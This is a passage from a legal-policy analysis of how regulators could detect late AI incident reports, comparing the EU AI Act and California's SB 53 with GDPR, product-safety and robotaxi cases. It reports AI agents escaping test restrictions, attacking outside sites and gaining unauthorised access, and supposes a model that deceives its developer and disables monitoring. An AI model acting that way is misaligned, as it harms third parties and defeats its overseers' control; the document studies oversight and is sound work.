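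Whether the RubyGems incident had to be reported depends on disputed facts. According to Euractiv, OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, there was probably nothing to report. The researchers say the agents attempted an attack, but an attempt that harmed nobody may still not meet the Act's definition. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

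The Code may require OpenAI to deal with both incidents even if neither was reportable. Hennis points out that three of its measures refer to "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act:

- A signatory must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its models' risks are no longer acceptable.
- Near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report.
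- Signatories must consider information about near misses when they identify the risks of a model.

An agent that escapes its restrictions but happens to do little damage is a near miss. The AI Office could therefore learn about it from an updated Model Report, though probably later and in less detail than from an incident report.

The Code also lists ways to monitor models after release, including watching public forums for unusual patterns of use. Hennis argues that this method could have caught the wiki takeover. Senior Commission officials had already said in July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). But forum monitoring is optional under the Code, so skipping it does not by itself break a commitment.

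### Two missing dates

Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, and the public doesn't know when the company became aware of the incident. Without those dates, the public can't judge whether the report met the "without undue delay" standard.

Suppose that OpenAI's leaders learned of the wiki takeover on 10 August. The table shows how much the filing date would matter under the Code's deadlines, which are five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to property. All the dates are invented except 4 September, when the researchers published their findings.

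| Report filed | Days after awareness | Against the 5-day deadline | Against the 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 4 | On time | On time |
| 24 August | 14 | 9 days late | On time |
| 4 September | 25 | 20 days late | 10 days late |

It is also unclear which deadline applied, if any. The Next Web observes that the Code gives no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no concrete harm.

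The AI Office can act even if the filing date stays secret, because it knows when the report arrived and can demand records of when OpenAI became aware of the incident. The secrecy mainly prevents everyone else from checking. Journalists and members of the European Parliament can't ask why the Commission tolerated a long delay if they don't know there was one. Other developers also lose an example of how long the AI Office will wait.

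The Commission has reasons to keep such details confidential. Companies may report more readily if they do not expect it to publish the timeline, and it has reason not to discuss evidence in a case it might open. But it could disclose a filing date without revealing anything about the company's security.

The date of awareness could also affect whether the Commission can impose a fine. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, so "weeks" earlier could fall before or after 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. If OpenAI filed a required report late but before 2 August, the Commission would face the objection that a fine would be retroactive. It would have a stronger case if the report was still missing after that date.

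The lack of a report on the RubyGems incident on 18 September does not show that OpenAI was late. If the company first learned of the incident from the researchers' disclosure on 11 September, the Code's five-day deadline passed on 16 September, but the 15-day deadline ran until 26 September. If its security team had noticed the activity in May, both deadlines would have passed months earlier.

### "Not just a tick-box"

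Regnier warned in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and that companies must be precise and accurate about the measures they intend to take. This warning concerns the content of reports, not their timing. Article 55 requires a provider to report possible corrective measures along with the incident, so a report filed promptly might still be inadequate if it only promises to "improve safeguards".

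The Code allows companies to file a short first report and update it later, so they don't have to decide how to fix a problem before reporting it. Otherwise, a demand for precision could encourage delay. A company that missed the first deadline because it was still working on its remedy would have a poor excuse, and the Commission could not reasonably expect a full remedy in a report due two days after an incident.

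### OpenAI's reporting framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it called the agents' behaviour "misalignment", meaning that they had acted in ways the company did not intend. It said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks, according to The Next Web. Euractiv reports that on 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up incident reporting and disclosed further cases of misalignment.

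The framework could bring more incidents to light, because misalignment covers much more than serious incidents under the AI Act. A model can ignore its instructions without injuring anyone or damaging property. But the framework does not change what OpenAI has to report to the AI Office, and the Commission cannot fine the company merely for breaking an internal policy.

The framework may still make it easier to prove that a report was late. If staff have to pass suspected incidents to a central team quickly, their messages should show when the company first knew about them.

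### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, did not initially name the recipients, but Inside IT, Stanciuc and others have since reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests.

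| When | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection of models against theft by people or AI; outside evaluators' access to models; responses to outside safety recommendations; monitoring of models after release |
| August | More than 30 AI companies | Compliance with copyright rules |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The breaches by their AI agents, and whether these affected organisations in the EU |
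| Reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents; effects in the EU; changes to safety practices; whether new models are harder to monitor |

The August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, Virkkunen explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking informally to the AI Office. The recipients included companies that had ignored informal questions about copyright. Cooperating informally may therefore delay a formal request, but OpenAI and Anthropic eventually received requests too.

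The public descriptions of the August requests do not mention late incident reports. But Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which includes the incident-reporting duty. The AI Office could have used those questions to ask how companies detect incidents and decide whether to report them.

The August documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but it can be fined for not answering only if the Commission has first issued a formal decision requiring an answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company that still fails to respond. Article 101 of the Act does not clearly require the second request, but sending one would make a fine easier to defend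 in court.

In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The requests to the two American companies concerned the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

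Neither Constantin nor Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the same Euronews report in more detail, explains what was missing. The Commission's later questions give some indication. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. A company could describe one well-known attack at length without answering any of these questions. A gap in a formal answer can also lead to a fine, which may not be true of a gap in a voluntary disclosure.

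It is unclear whether the questions reported in November were a new round or a fuller description of the October requests, since both covered effects in the EU. The question about the total number of incidents is the most useful for finding missing reports. If a company lists ten losses of control and the AI Office has received a report about only one, the Office can ask why the other nine did not qualify for reporting.

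### What has followed

The Commission has issued several public warnings but has not announced a formal case. On 11 September, Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing them, according to Cornelißen.

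In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the full range of enforcement powers. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims independently, Uuk reports. Such checks could help the AI Office establish when a company discovered a problem.

The companies' replies could still lead to formal investigations. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the Commission's first case might concern how the companies tested their models rather than how quickly they reported the incidents.

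### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers quoted in coverage of the October requests argue that this exemption covers both companies' test incidents. If they are right, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so a late report would not have broken the law.

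The facts of that attack partly support this argument. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. Article 55 applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. The exemption is also sensible, because developers need to run tests that might fail, and having to report every failed experiment could discourage them from testing for dangerous behaviour.

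But the agents also used a second model. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes the attacker as an agent powered by two OpenAI models. The anonymous article on the Commission's July briefing identifies one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears to be a version of the GPT-5.6 model that OpenAI released as a preview in June. If that model was already on the EU market, the Commission can argue that the exemption no longer covered it, even when OpenAI used it in a test.

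The Commission has another argument based on the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission about a powerful model can also begin before training. Both provisions suggest that the Act covers at least some conduct before a launch. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never intends to release, because such a model might never have a "provider" in the Act's sense.

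The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Although the agents attacked real companies over the internet, their accidental escape does not fit this definition well, because OpenAI intended the test to stay in an isolated environment.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the Act may not require reports of future incidents. The duty to report could depend on whether a released model was involved. Suppose a company tests a released model and an unreleased model together, and they break into a hospital's network. The company might have to report the attack because of the released model. If the unreleased model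 had carried out the same attack alone, the company could argue that it was exempt from reporting, even though the hospital would have suffered the same harm.

This distinction would be a poor basis for deciding which incidents a regulator hears about. A company's newest models may be more dangerous than its released ones, and the company may know less about how they behave. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that providers must address, and both can appear during testing.

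It is also unclear whether the agents in the wiki and RubyGems incidents used released models, as neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly. If they did, the main question is whether the harm was serious enough to report. If they used only unreleased models, OpenAI could also argue that the reporting duty did not apply.

The exemption would be less useful to a company that gave false answers about an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask them for information to check whether they comply with the Act. A company could object that a question about internal tests goes beyond that power, but objecting openly would be much safer than giving a misleading answer.

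## Late reports under older laws: data breaches, product hazards and robotaxi crashes

No authority appears to have penalised a developer for a late frontier AI notification, so the best guide to the possible penalties comes from older reporting laws. Regulators have penalised Twitter, Booking.com, the exercise company Peloton and the robotaxi company Cruise for late or incomplete reports. Twitter and Booking.com paid less than 1 percent of the legal maximum, while Peloton paid the full maximum for its delay. Much of the evidence in these cases came from the companies themselves, often from the late report.

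### What the companies reported, and when

Twitter and Booking.com both missed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deadline for reporting a personal data breach, which gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell its data protection authority. Twitter's breach came from a software bug that made users' private tweets public if they changed their email address using an Android device. The bug affected at least 88,726 people in Europe, according to *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020), the decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Twitter reported the breach on 8 January 2019, about two days late by the DPC's count.

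Booking.com learned of a data breach on 13 January 2019 but did not tell the Dutch data protection authority until 7 February, 22 days after the deadline, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. Fraudsters had telephoned hotels in the United Arab Emirates and persuaded staff to reveal their login details for Booking.com's system, according to Mayer Brown's *Booking.com fined by Dutch data protection authority* (2021). The fraudsters gained access to the records of more than 4,000 customers.

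In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" when it has information suggesting that a product is dangerously defective. According to CPSC's settlement, *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 of people, pets and objects being pulled under the rear of its Tread+ treadmill. The company told the agency on 4 March 2021, a day after learning that a six-year-old child had died. By then it had more than 150 reports, 13 of them involving injuries.

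Cruise reported a 2023 robotaxi crash on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. At the time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required companies with automated driving systems to report certain crashes within one day and to update the report on the tenth day. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved off again and dragged the person about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company filed reports on 3 and 11 October that did not mention the dragging, and first described it in a report on 3 November.

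In a recent case closely resembling Peloton's, CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) announced in August 2026 that Johnson had failed to report immediately that one of its treadmills could speed up or stop by itself. Johnson had received at least 874 reports of the fault, including 71 injuries, between March 2018 and October 2022. The CPSC had only provisionally accepted the settlement at the time of the announcement.

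| | Twitter (2020) | Booking.com (2021) | Peloton (2023) | Cruise (2024) | Johnson (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | Immediately | One day, with an update on day ten | Immediately |
| Failure | About 2 days late | 22 days late | About two years late | Omitted the dragging for a month | Late; complaints began in 2018 |
| How the regulator found out | Twitter's late report | Apparently Booking.com's late report | Peloton's late report | Cruise's video and later report | Not public |
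| Evidence of knowledge | Internal assessment on 3 January | Notice to the company on 13 January | Complaints and planned safety changes | The company's own video | Complaints and production changes |
| Legal maximum | $69.2 million | About $300 million | $16.025 million | $105 million for a related series, before inflation | Probably close to the sum paid |
| Paid for the reporting failure | $500,000 | €475,000 | $16.025 million | $1.5 million | $16.875 million |
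| Share of the maximum | 0.7 percent | About 0.2 percent | 100 percent | About 1 percent | Probably close to 100 percent |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.014 percent | About 0.004 percent | About 0.4 percent | Under 0.001 percent | Unknown |

Of these regulators, only the DPC published the revenue figure it used. The other shares are estimates based on annual revenue of about $15 billion for Booking.com's parent company in 2019, $4 billion for Peloton in its 2021 financial year and $172 billion for Cruise's parent, General Motors, in 2023. If the Dutch authority counted only Booking.com's own turnover, the maximum fine was lower.

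### When a company counts as knowing

Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for reporting the breach, argued that its report was on time. It said that its 72 hours began when its data protection officer found out on 7 January 2019, a day before it reported. An outside contractor had received a description of the bug on 26 December 2018 and passed its assessment to Twitter Inc., the American parent, on 29 December. The parent began its review on 2 January and decided the next day that this was a potential data breach. The officer heard about it four days later because the parent's staff had forgotten to add the officer to the internal incident ticket.

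The DPC decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest. Twitter Inc. legally counted as the subsidiary's contractor, and the DPC's summary of the case, *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021), reasons that the deadline would lose its effect if it depended on a contractor following its own procedures. Inside Privacy's *Twitter Fine* calls this standard being "constructively aware", meaning that the deadline runs from when a working procedure would have told the company. The DPC also rejected the winter holidays as an excuse for the gap between 29 December and 2 January, since Twitter's service had kept running.

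The same reasoning would fit the EU's Code of Practice for AI, whose deadlines also run from awareness. If a developer's security team understood an incident on Monday and its lawyers learned of it on Friday, the developer would struggle to argue that the reporting period began on Friday. But the Irish decision does not bind the AI Office, and the word "discovering" in California's law may make that argument easier.

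Whether Booking.com reported late depended on when the 72-hour period began. The company told the affected customers on 4 February and the regulator on 7 February, so its report would have been roughly on time if the period had started when it wrote to customers.

The CPSC inferred Peloton's knowledge from its actions. While the first complaints were arriving, Peloton began moving a warning label to the rear of the treadmill and studied whether to add a guard there. CPSC staff often treat such changes as evidence that a company had reportable information, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC’s Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023). Johnson had likewise changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard. Under the product safety law, a company acts "knowingly" if a reasonable person taking due care would have known, so the agency did not need to show that anyone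 had decided to hide the problem. Peloton settled without admitting that it had broken the law or that the treadmill was defective.

A drawback of this way of proving knowledge is that a company that quietly fixes a problem creates evidence against itself. An AI developer that tightened its test environment after a strange alert, and reported the incident months later, would create similar evidence. A regulator can partly offset this drawback by giving credit for repairs, as the DPC did for Twitter's work on the bug.

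Cruise's knowledge was easier to date because it had given NHTSA a video of the whole crash, including the dragging, before it filed its first report. NHTSA asserted that Cruise therefore knew what it was leaving out. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether that was true.

### How the lateness came to light

Twitter's own reporting form showed that it had missed the 72-hour deadline. In the section on reasons for the delay, Twitter wrote that nobody had appreciated the bug's severity until 3 January, but it didn't send the form until 8 January. The DPC opened an inquiry two weeks later.

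The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also found that Twitter had broken the GDPR's requirement to document a breach well enough for the regulator to check whether it was reported properly. Twitter's data protection officer had learned of the bug in conversation, so the company had no timestamped proof of when that happened. Twitter offered a sworn statement instead, but the DPC gave it no credit for the offer, reasoning that it was acting in its own interests. A company that cannot show when it learned of a breach may therefore be penalised for the missing record, even if the regulator cannot prove that the report was late.

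Peloton's case also appears to have started with its own report, although the CPSC would probably have learned of the child's death anyway. The report was incomplete, and the agency had to subpoena customers' contact details. The public summaries of Booking.com's case mention no earlier tip-off. Cruise's case differs because NHTSA already had the video when the misleading reports arrived, but someone at the agency still had to compare a report with the video to see that it was incomplete.

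In three of the four older cases, the company's late report apparently exposed the delay. That does not show that late reporters usually get caught. A company that never reports may never appear in a list of penalties, and these cases don't indicate how many such companies exist.

### How far the penalties fell below the maximum

In March 2020, the DPC told Twitter that it was considering a fine of up to $500,000. By May it had lowered the range to $150,000–$300,000, partly because it had no direct evidence that the delay had harmed users. Other European regulators objected. Humphries and Halpin (2020) reported in *Irish watchdog fines Twitter in landmark for EU data privacy regime* that Austria wanted at least €25 million and Germany between €7.3 million and €22 million. The EDPB ordered the DPC to increase the fine but didn't set the amount, and the DPC settled on $500,000, or about €450,000.

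Austria's minimum was therefore more than 50 times the final fine. Both regulators were applying a law that requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the AI Act uses the same words. An AI developer can't learn much from that phrase about how much it would pay. It also could not expect the same dispute between national regulators, because the European Commission itself sets AI Act fines for these models.

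The decision put the maximum fine at $69.2 million, 2 percent of Twitter Inc.'s 2019 revenue of $3.46 billion, though Humphries and Halpin gave it as $60 million. Two of the DPC's choices could matter under the AI Act. It used the latest annual revenue available when it made its decision, not revenue from the year before the infringement. It also counted the whole group's revenue, because EU competition law presumes that a parent controls a subsidiary it fully owns. The GDPR's recitals refer to competition law on this point, so the precedent helps the AI Office but may not settle how Article 101 works.

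Peloton's penalty reached 100 percent of the maximum, a larger share than Twitter's, mainly because the maximum was low. Arnold & Porter confirm that $16.025 million was the most the law allowed for late reporting in that period, and *Commissioner Mary T. Boyle Statement on Peloton's Agreement* (2023) describes the settlement as closely tracking the statutory maximum. A cap of 2 percent of revenue, like the one Twitter faced, would have been about $80 million. The harm was also much worse than in Twitter's case. Johnson's penalty was $850,000 larger than Peloton's and, because the cap rises with inflation, was probably also near the limit.

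Peloton paid another $3.04 million for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall, or $80,000 each. That was almost a fifth of what it paid for not reporting a hazard in some 125,000 treadmills for two years. The size of a penalty depends heavily on whether a law counts violations one by one or caps them as a group, and California's SB 53 leaves this unclear.

Cruise's case shows what an express rule for counting by day can do. NHTSA treats each day of non-compliance as a separate violation. The statute allows up to $21,000 per violation per day and $105 million for a related series, before adjustments for inflation. Cruise's first report was incomplete for 31 days and its second for 23, which makes 54 daily violations:

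54 × $21,000 = $1.134 million

Cruise paid $1.5 million, about 1 percent of the $105 million cap for a series of violations but more than this daily count would produce without an inflation adjustment. The settlement also covered Cruise's other crash reports, four of which it had amended to add missing details. NHTSA did not publish its calculation, so the comparison shows only that the penalty was less lenient than the cap suggests.

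The European ratios give a rough sense of scale for AI, though not a forecast. For a developer with turnover of €300 billion, the AI Act's cap is €9 billion. A fine at the same share of the cap as Twitter's would be about €65 million, and one at Booking.com's share would be under €20 million. The fixed caps in California and New York are more like the one Peloton faced, and a court might well impose the maximum if a late report had contributed to a death. But the maximum for a single first violation would be $1 million, a sixteenth of what Peloton paid for reporting late.

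The companies also accepted obligations that may have burdened them more than the money they paid. Peloton must send the CPSC a sworn report on its compliance every year for five years. Cruise had to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates and known traffic violations, under an order lasting at least two years. Cruise had already suspended driverless operations nationwide after California regulators called its cars a danger to the public, as Chapman (2024) reports in *NHTSA*. The suspension resulted from the crash and the state's safety concerns, so it was not part of the penalty for bad reporting.

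### Why frontier AI may turn out differently

Privacy regulators have far more enforcement experience than the AI Office. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Booking.com B.V* ranks the company's fine 254th of 3,059 recorded under the GDPR, larger than nine in ten of the others, though it was only about 0.2 percent of the maximum. With so many past decisions, a company's lawyers can estimate the likely fine for a late report. Booking.com did not plan to appeal, according to Willkie (2021). The first AI developer to be fined will have no such record to consult, and so more reason to contest the fine.

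It is also easier to tell when a report is due under the older laws than under the AI laws. Cruise's car hitting a pedestrian was clearly a crash, and Twitter accepted that its bug was a reportable breach. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI owed no report for the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal tests. A regulator would have to establish that the Act does cover them before it could find a report late. The duty to report is less clear in product safety, where companies can dispute whether complaints amount to a defect, but the CPSC has had more than 50 years to develop its approach.

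Even an experienced regulator can be slow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took almost two years and wrote a decision of nearly 200 pages about a notification that was about two days late. The Dublin Circuit Court confirmed the fine ten months after that, according to the DPC's *Confirmation of Fine* (2021). The DPC spent part of the two years consulting other countries' regulators. The European Commission can avoid that step, but its first AI case will probably involve harder technical questions.

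Penalties for late AI reports could be higher or lower than these. Twitter's fine was small partly because nobody could show that the delay had hurt anyone. In Peloton's case, a commissioner said in a statement published by the CPSC that the child "might still be alive today" if the company had reported on time. A late AI report that let an attack spread to other companies would be more like Peloton's case than Twitter's, while a late threshold notice for a harmless model might bring no fine. The table's well-known cases also exclude late reports that regulators chose to overlook, so the average late report under the older laws probably costs a company much less than those in the table.

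## How a regulator could learn that a deadline was missed

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a fair description of how missed deadlines would be discovered, and it largely fits New York and the EU too. Outsiders sometimes discover an incident, but the evidence of when the company learned of it is mostly in the company's files or known only to its staff.

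### "Trust but verify"

ARI is concerned that without mandatory outside checks, California will enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases". It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which said independent verification was necessary to validate the industry's claims. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also concludes that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance, and that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

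In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing the law, Singer and colleagues take a more favourable view, based on the same 2025 report. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a response to uncertainty. Writing detailed rules too early may entrench ineffective ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks, so it makes sense to start with a law that generates evidence.

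This is a decent defence of SB 53's safety frameworks, because an agency can read a framework and ask experts whether it is any good. It works less well for incident reports. If a company stays silent, Cal OES has no claim to verify, and SB 53 gives the agency no power to inspect a developer's files. Bastians and Herbosch value reporting duties because these duties protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", dangers they don't know to look for, but a regulator doesn't know to look for a breach of the reporting duty either. The Carnegie report accepts that California still has to build its capacity to assess companies, so its disagreement with ARI is partly about whether to pass the law first and add verification later.

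### Victims and outside researchers

Outsiders exposed the best-known incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the German wiki. A victim's server logs can show to the minute when an attack happened, but seldom when the developer learned that its model was responsible.

The exception is when the outsider contacts the company. If a researcher emails a developer's security team on 3 June with proof that the developer's agents broke into a server, the developer can hardly claim it discovered the incident on 20 June. The EU's Code of Practice makes such emails more likely. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must let users and other third parties report incidents through clear channels, and must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases. A regulator could therefore ask a company for the outside reports it received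 and get a dated list of warnings.

Outsiders can take days or months to notice or report an incident. Hugging Face noticed its attackers within days, but nearly four months passed before researchers described the wiki takeover. Many victims will not know that an AI agent attacked them, let alone whose it was, and some would rather not publicise a breach. Some reportable events have no outside victim. For example, if a model deceives its developer and disables the company's monitoring, only the company could notice.

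### Employees

An employee may know that an incident happened, when the company discovered it and that nobody has reported it. No other source outside management is likely to know all three. An employee can also come forward the day after the deadline passes, so employee reports are potentially the fastest channel.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. A missed reporting deadline is such a violation. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody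 has broken a law.

Critics, including in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, say the law defines a covered employee too narrowly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people who qualify. The narrow definition matters less for late reports than for other dangers, because the general whistleblower law protects employees outside the safety team as well as those on it when they complain that the company broke the law. It matters more when an incident falls just below the reporting threshold. An employee outside the safety team who warned the state about an event like the Hugging Face attack might have to show that they reasonably believed the company had to report it.

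Employees can call the Attorney General's hotline. Large frontier developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, give the person who complained monthly updates on the investigation, and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If directors received a complaint in March about an unreported incident and the company didn't report it until June, the minutes of the March briefing could be useful evidence that its leaders already knew about the incident.

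EU law protects more people. The Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run an online tool for anonymous tips since November 2025.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, board members, job applicants, and relatives or colleagues who might suffer retaliation |
| Where they can report | The Attorney General, other government agencies, or managers and colleagues with authority to act | National authorities, EU bodies such as the AI Office, or an internal channel |
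| Going to the press | No express protection | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger or an authority's failure to act |
| Confidentiality of reports to an authority | No specific guarantee | Authorities must protect the person's identity |
| Fine for retaliation | Up to $10,000 per violation | Set by each member state |

California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is a hundredth of the maximum penalty for the late report itself, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the fine will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The institute expects successful plaintiffs to receive damages, but Tech Policy Press finds the remedies ambiguous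 and predicts long, expensive litigation.

An engineer in California who tells the AI Office that their company has missed an EU deadline may not be protected under either system. This matters because much of the evidence about American developers is in California. The Directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it may not cover someone who works in San Francisco. California's general whistleblower law protects reports about violations of American federal, state or local rules, which don't include the AI Act. The engineer would be safer reporting to the Attorney General if the same delay also broke SB 53.

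AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, while New York's general whistleblowing law covers them.

Even a protected employee may not know whether the company has filed a report. The institute sees a benefit in this uncertainty, because it gives the company a reason to tell staff when it has filed one, so that they don't call the Attorney General needlessly.

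### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, may have made its employees more cautious about speaking to outsiders. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026 and reported that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

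The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

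OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because they don't know what the researchers shared.

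Neither side has suggested that the researchers exposed a late or missing notification, but the case shows how little protection an employee may have when disclosing information to someone other than an authority. METR is a private organisation, so SB 53 does not list disclosures to it as protected, even when the information is highly relevant to safety. The letter also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that were once a normal part of working at OpenAI. If that is true, evaluators will hear less from staff about incidents, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

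### Independent evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a late report before a scandal reveals it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that it is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

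*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

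An evaluator who can read a company's internal messages might see an alert on Monday, a meeting about it on Tuesday and no report a month later. But someone would have to ask the evaluator to look for missed reports. METR's November study was about the pace of research, and its earlier investigation at OpenAI excluded how well the company had responded. An evaluator would also need to know what the company had filed with Cal OES or the AI Office, which is normally confidential.

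SB 53 does not require outside evaluators to tell the state about an unreported incident. They may report one through the Cal OES portal, which is open to the public, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from doing so. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities, but it has no equivalent rule for outside evaluators. It also does not protect evaluators from retaliation, so a company could respond to a report by ending their access.

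Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators would "report incidents". In the pledge, as quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he does not say who would receive those reports. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether METR may take an unreported incident to a regulator.

Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, answers the question in the essay's title with an unqualified no. METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and by its own account some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors work for a public authority. METR might still do honest and useful work, as its open account of the redactions suggests. But a regulator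 can't count on learning about a missed deadline from people who have no duty to mention it.

### Formal requests for documents

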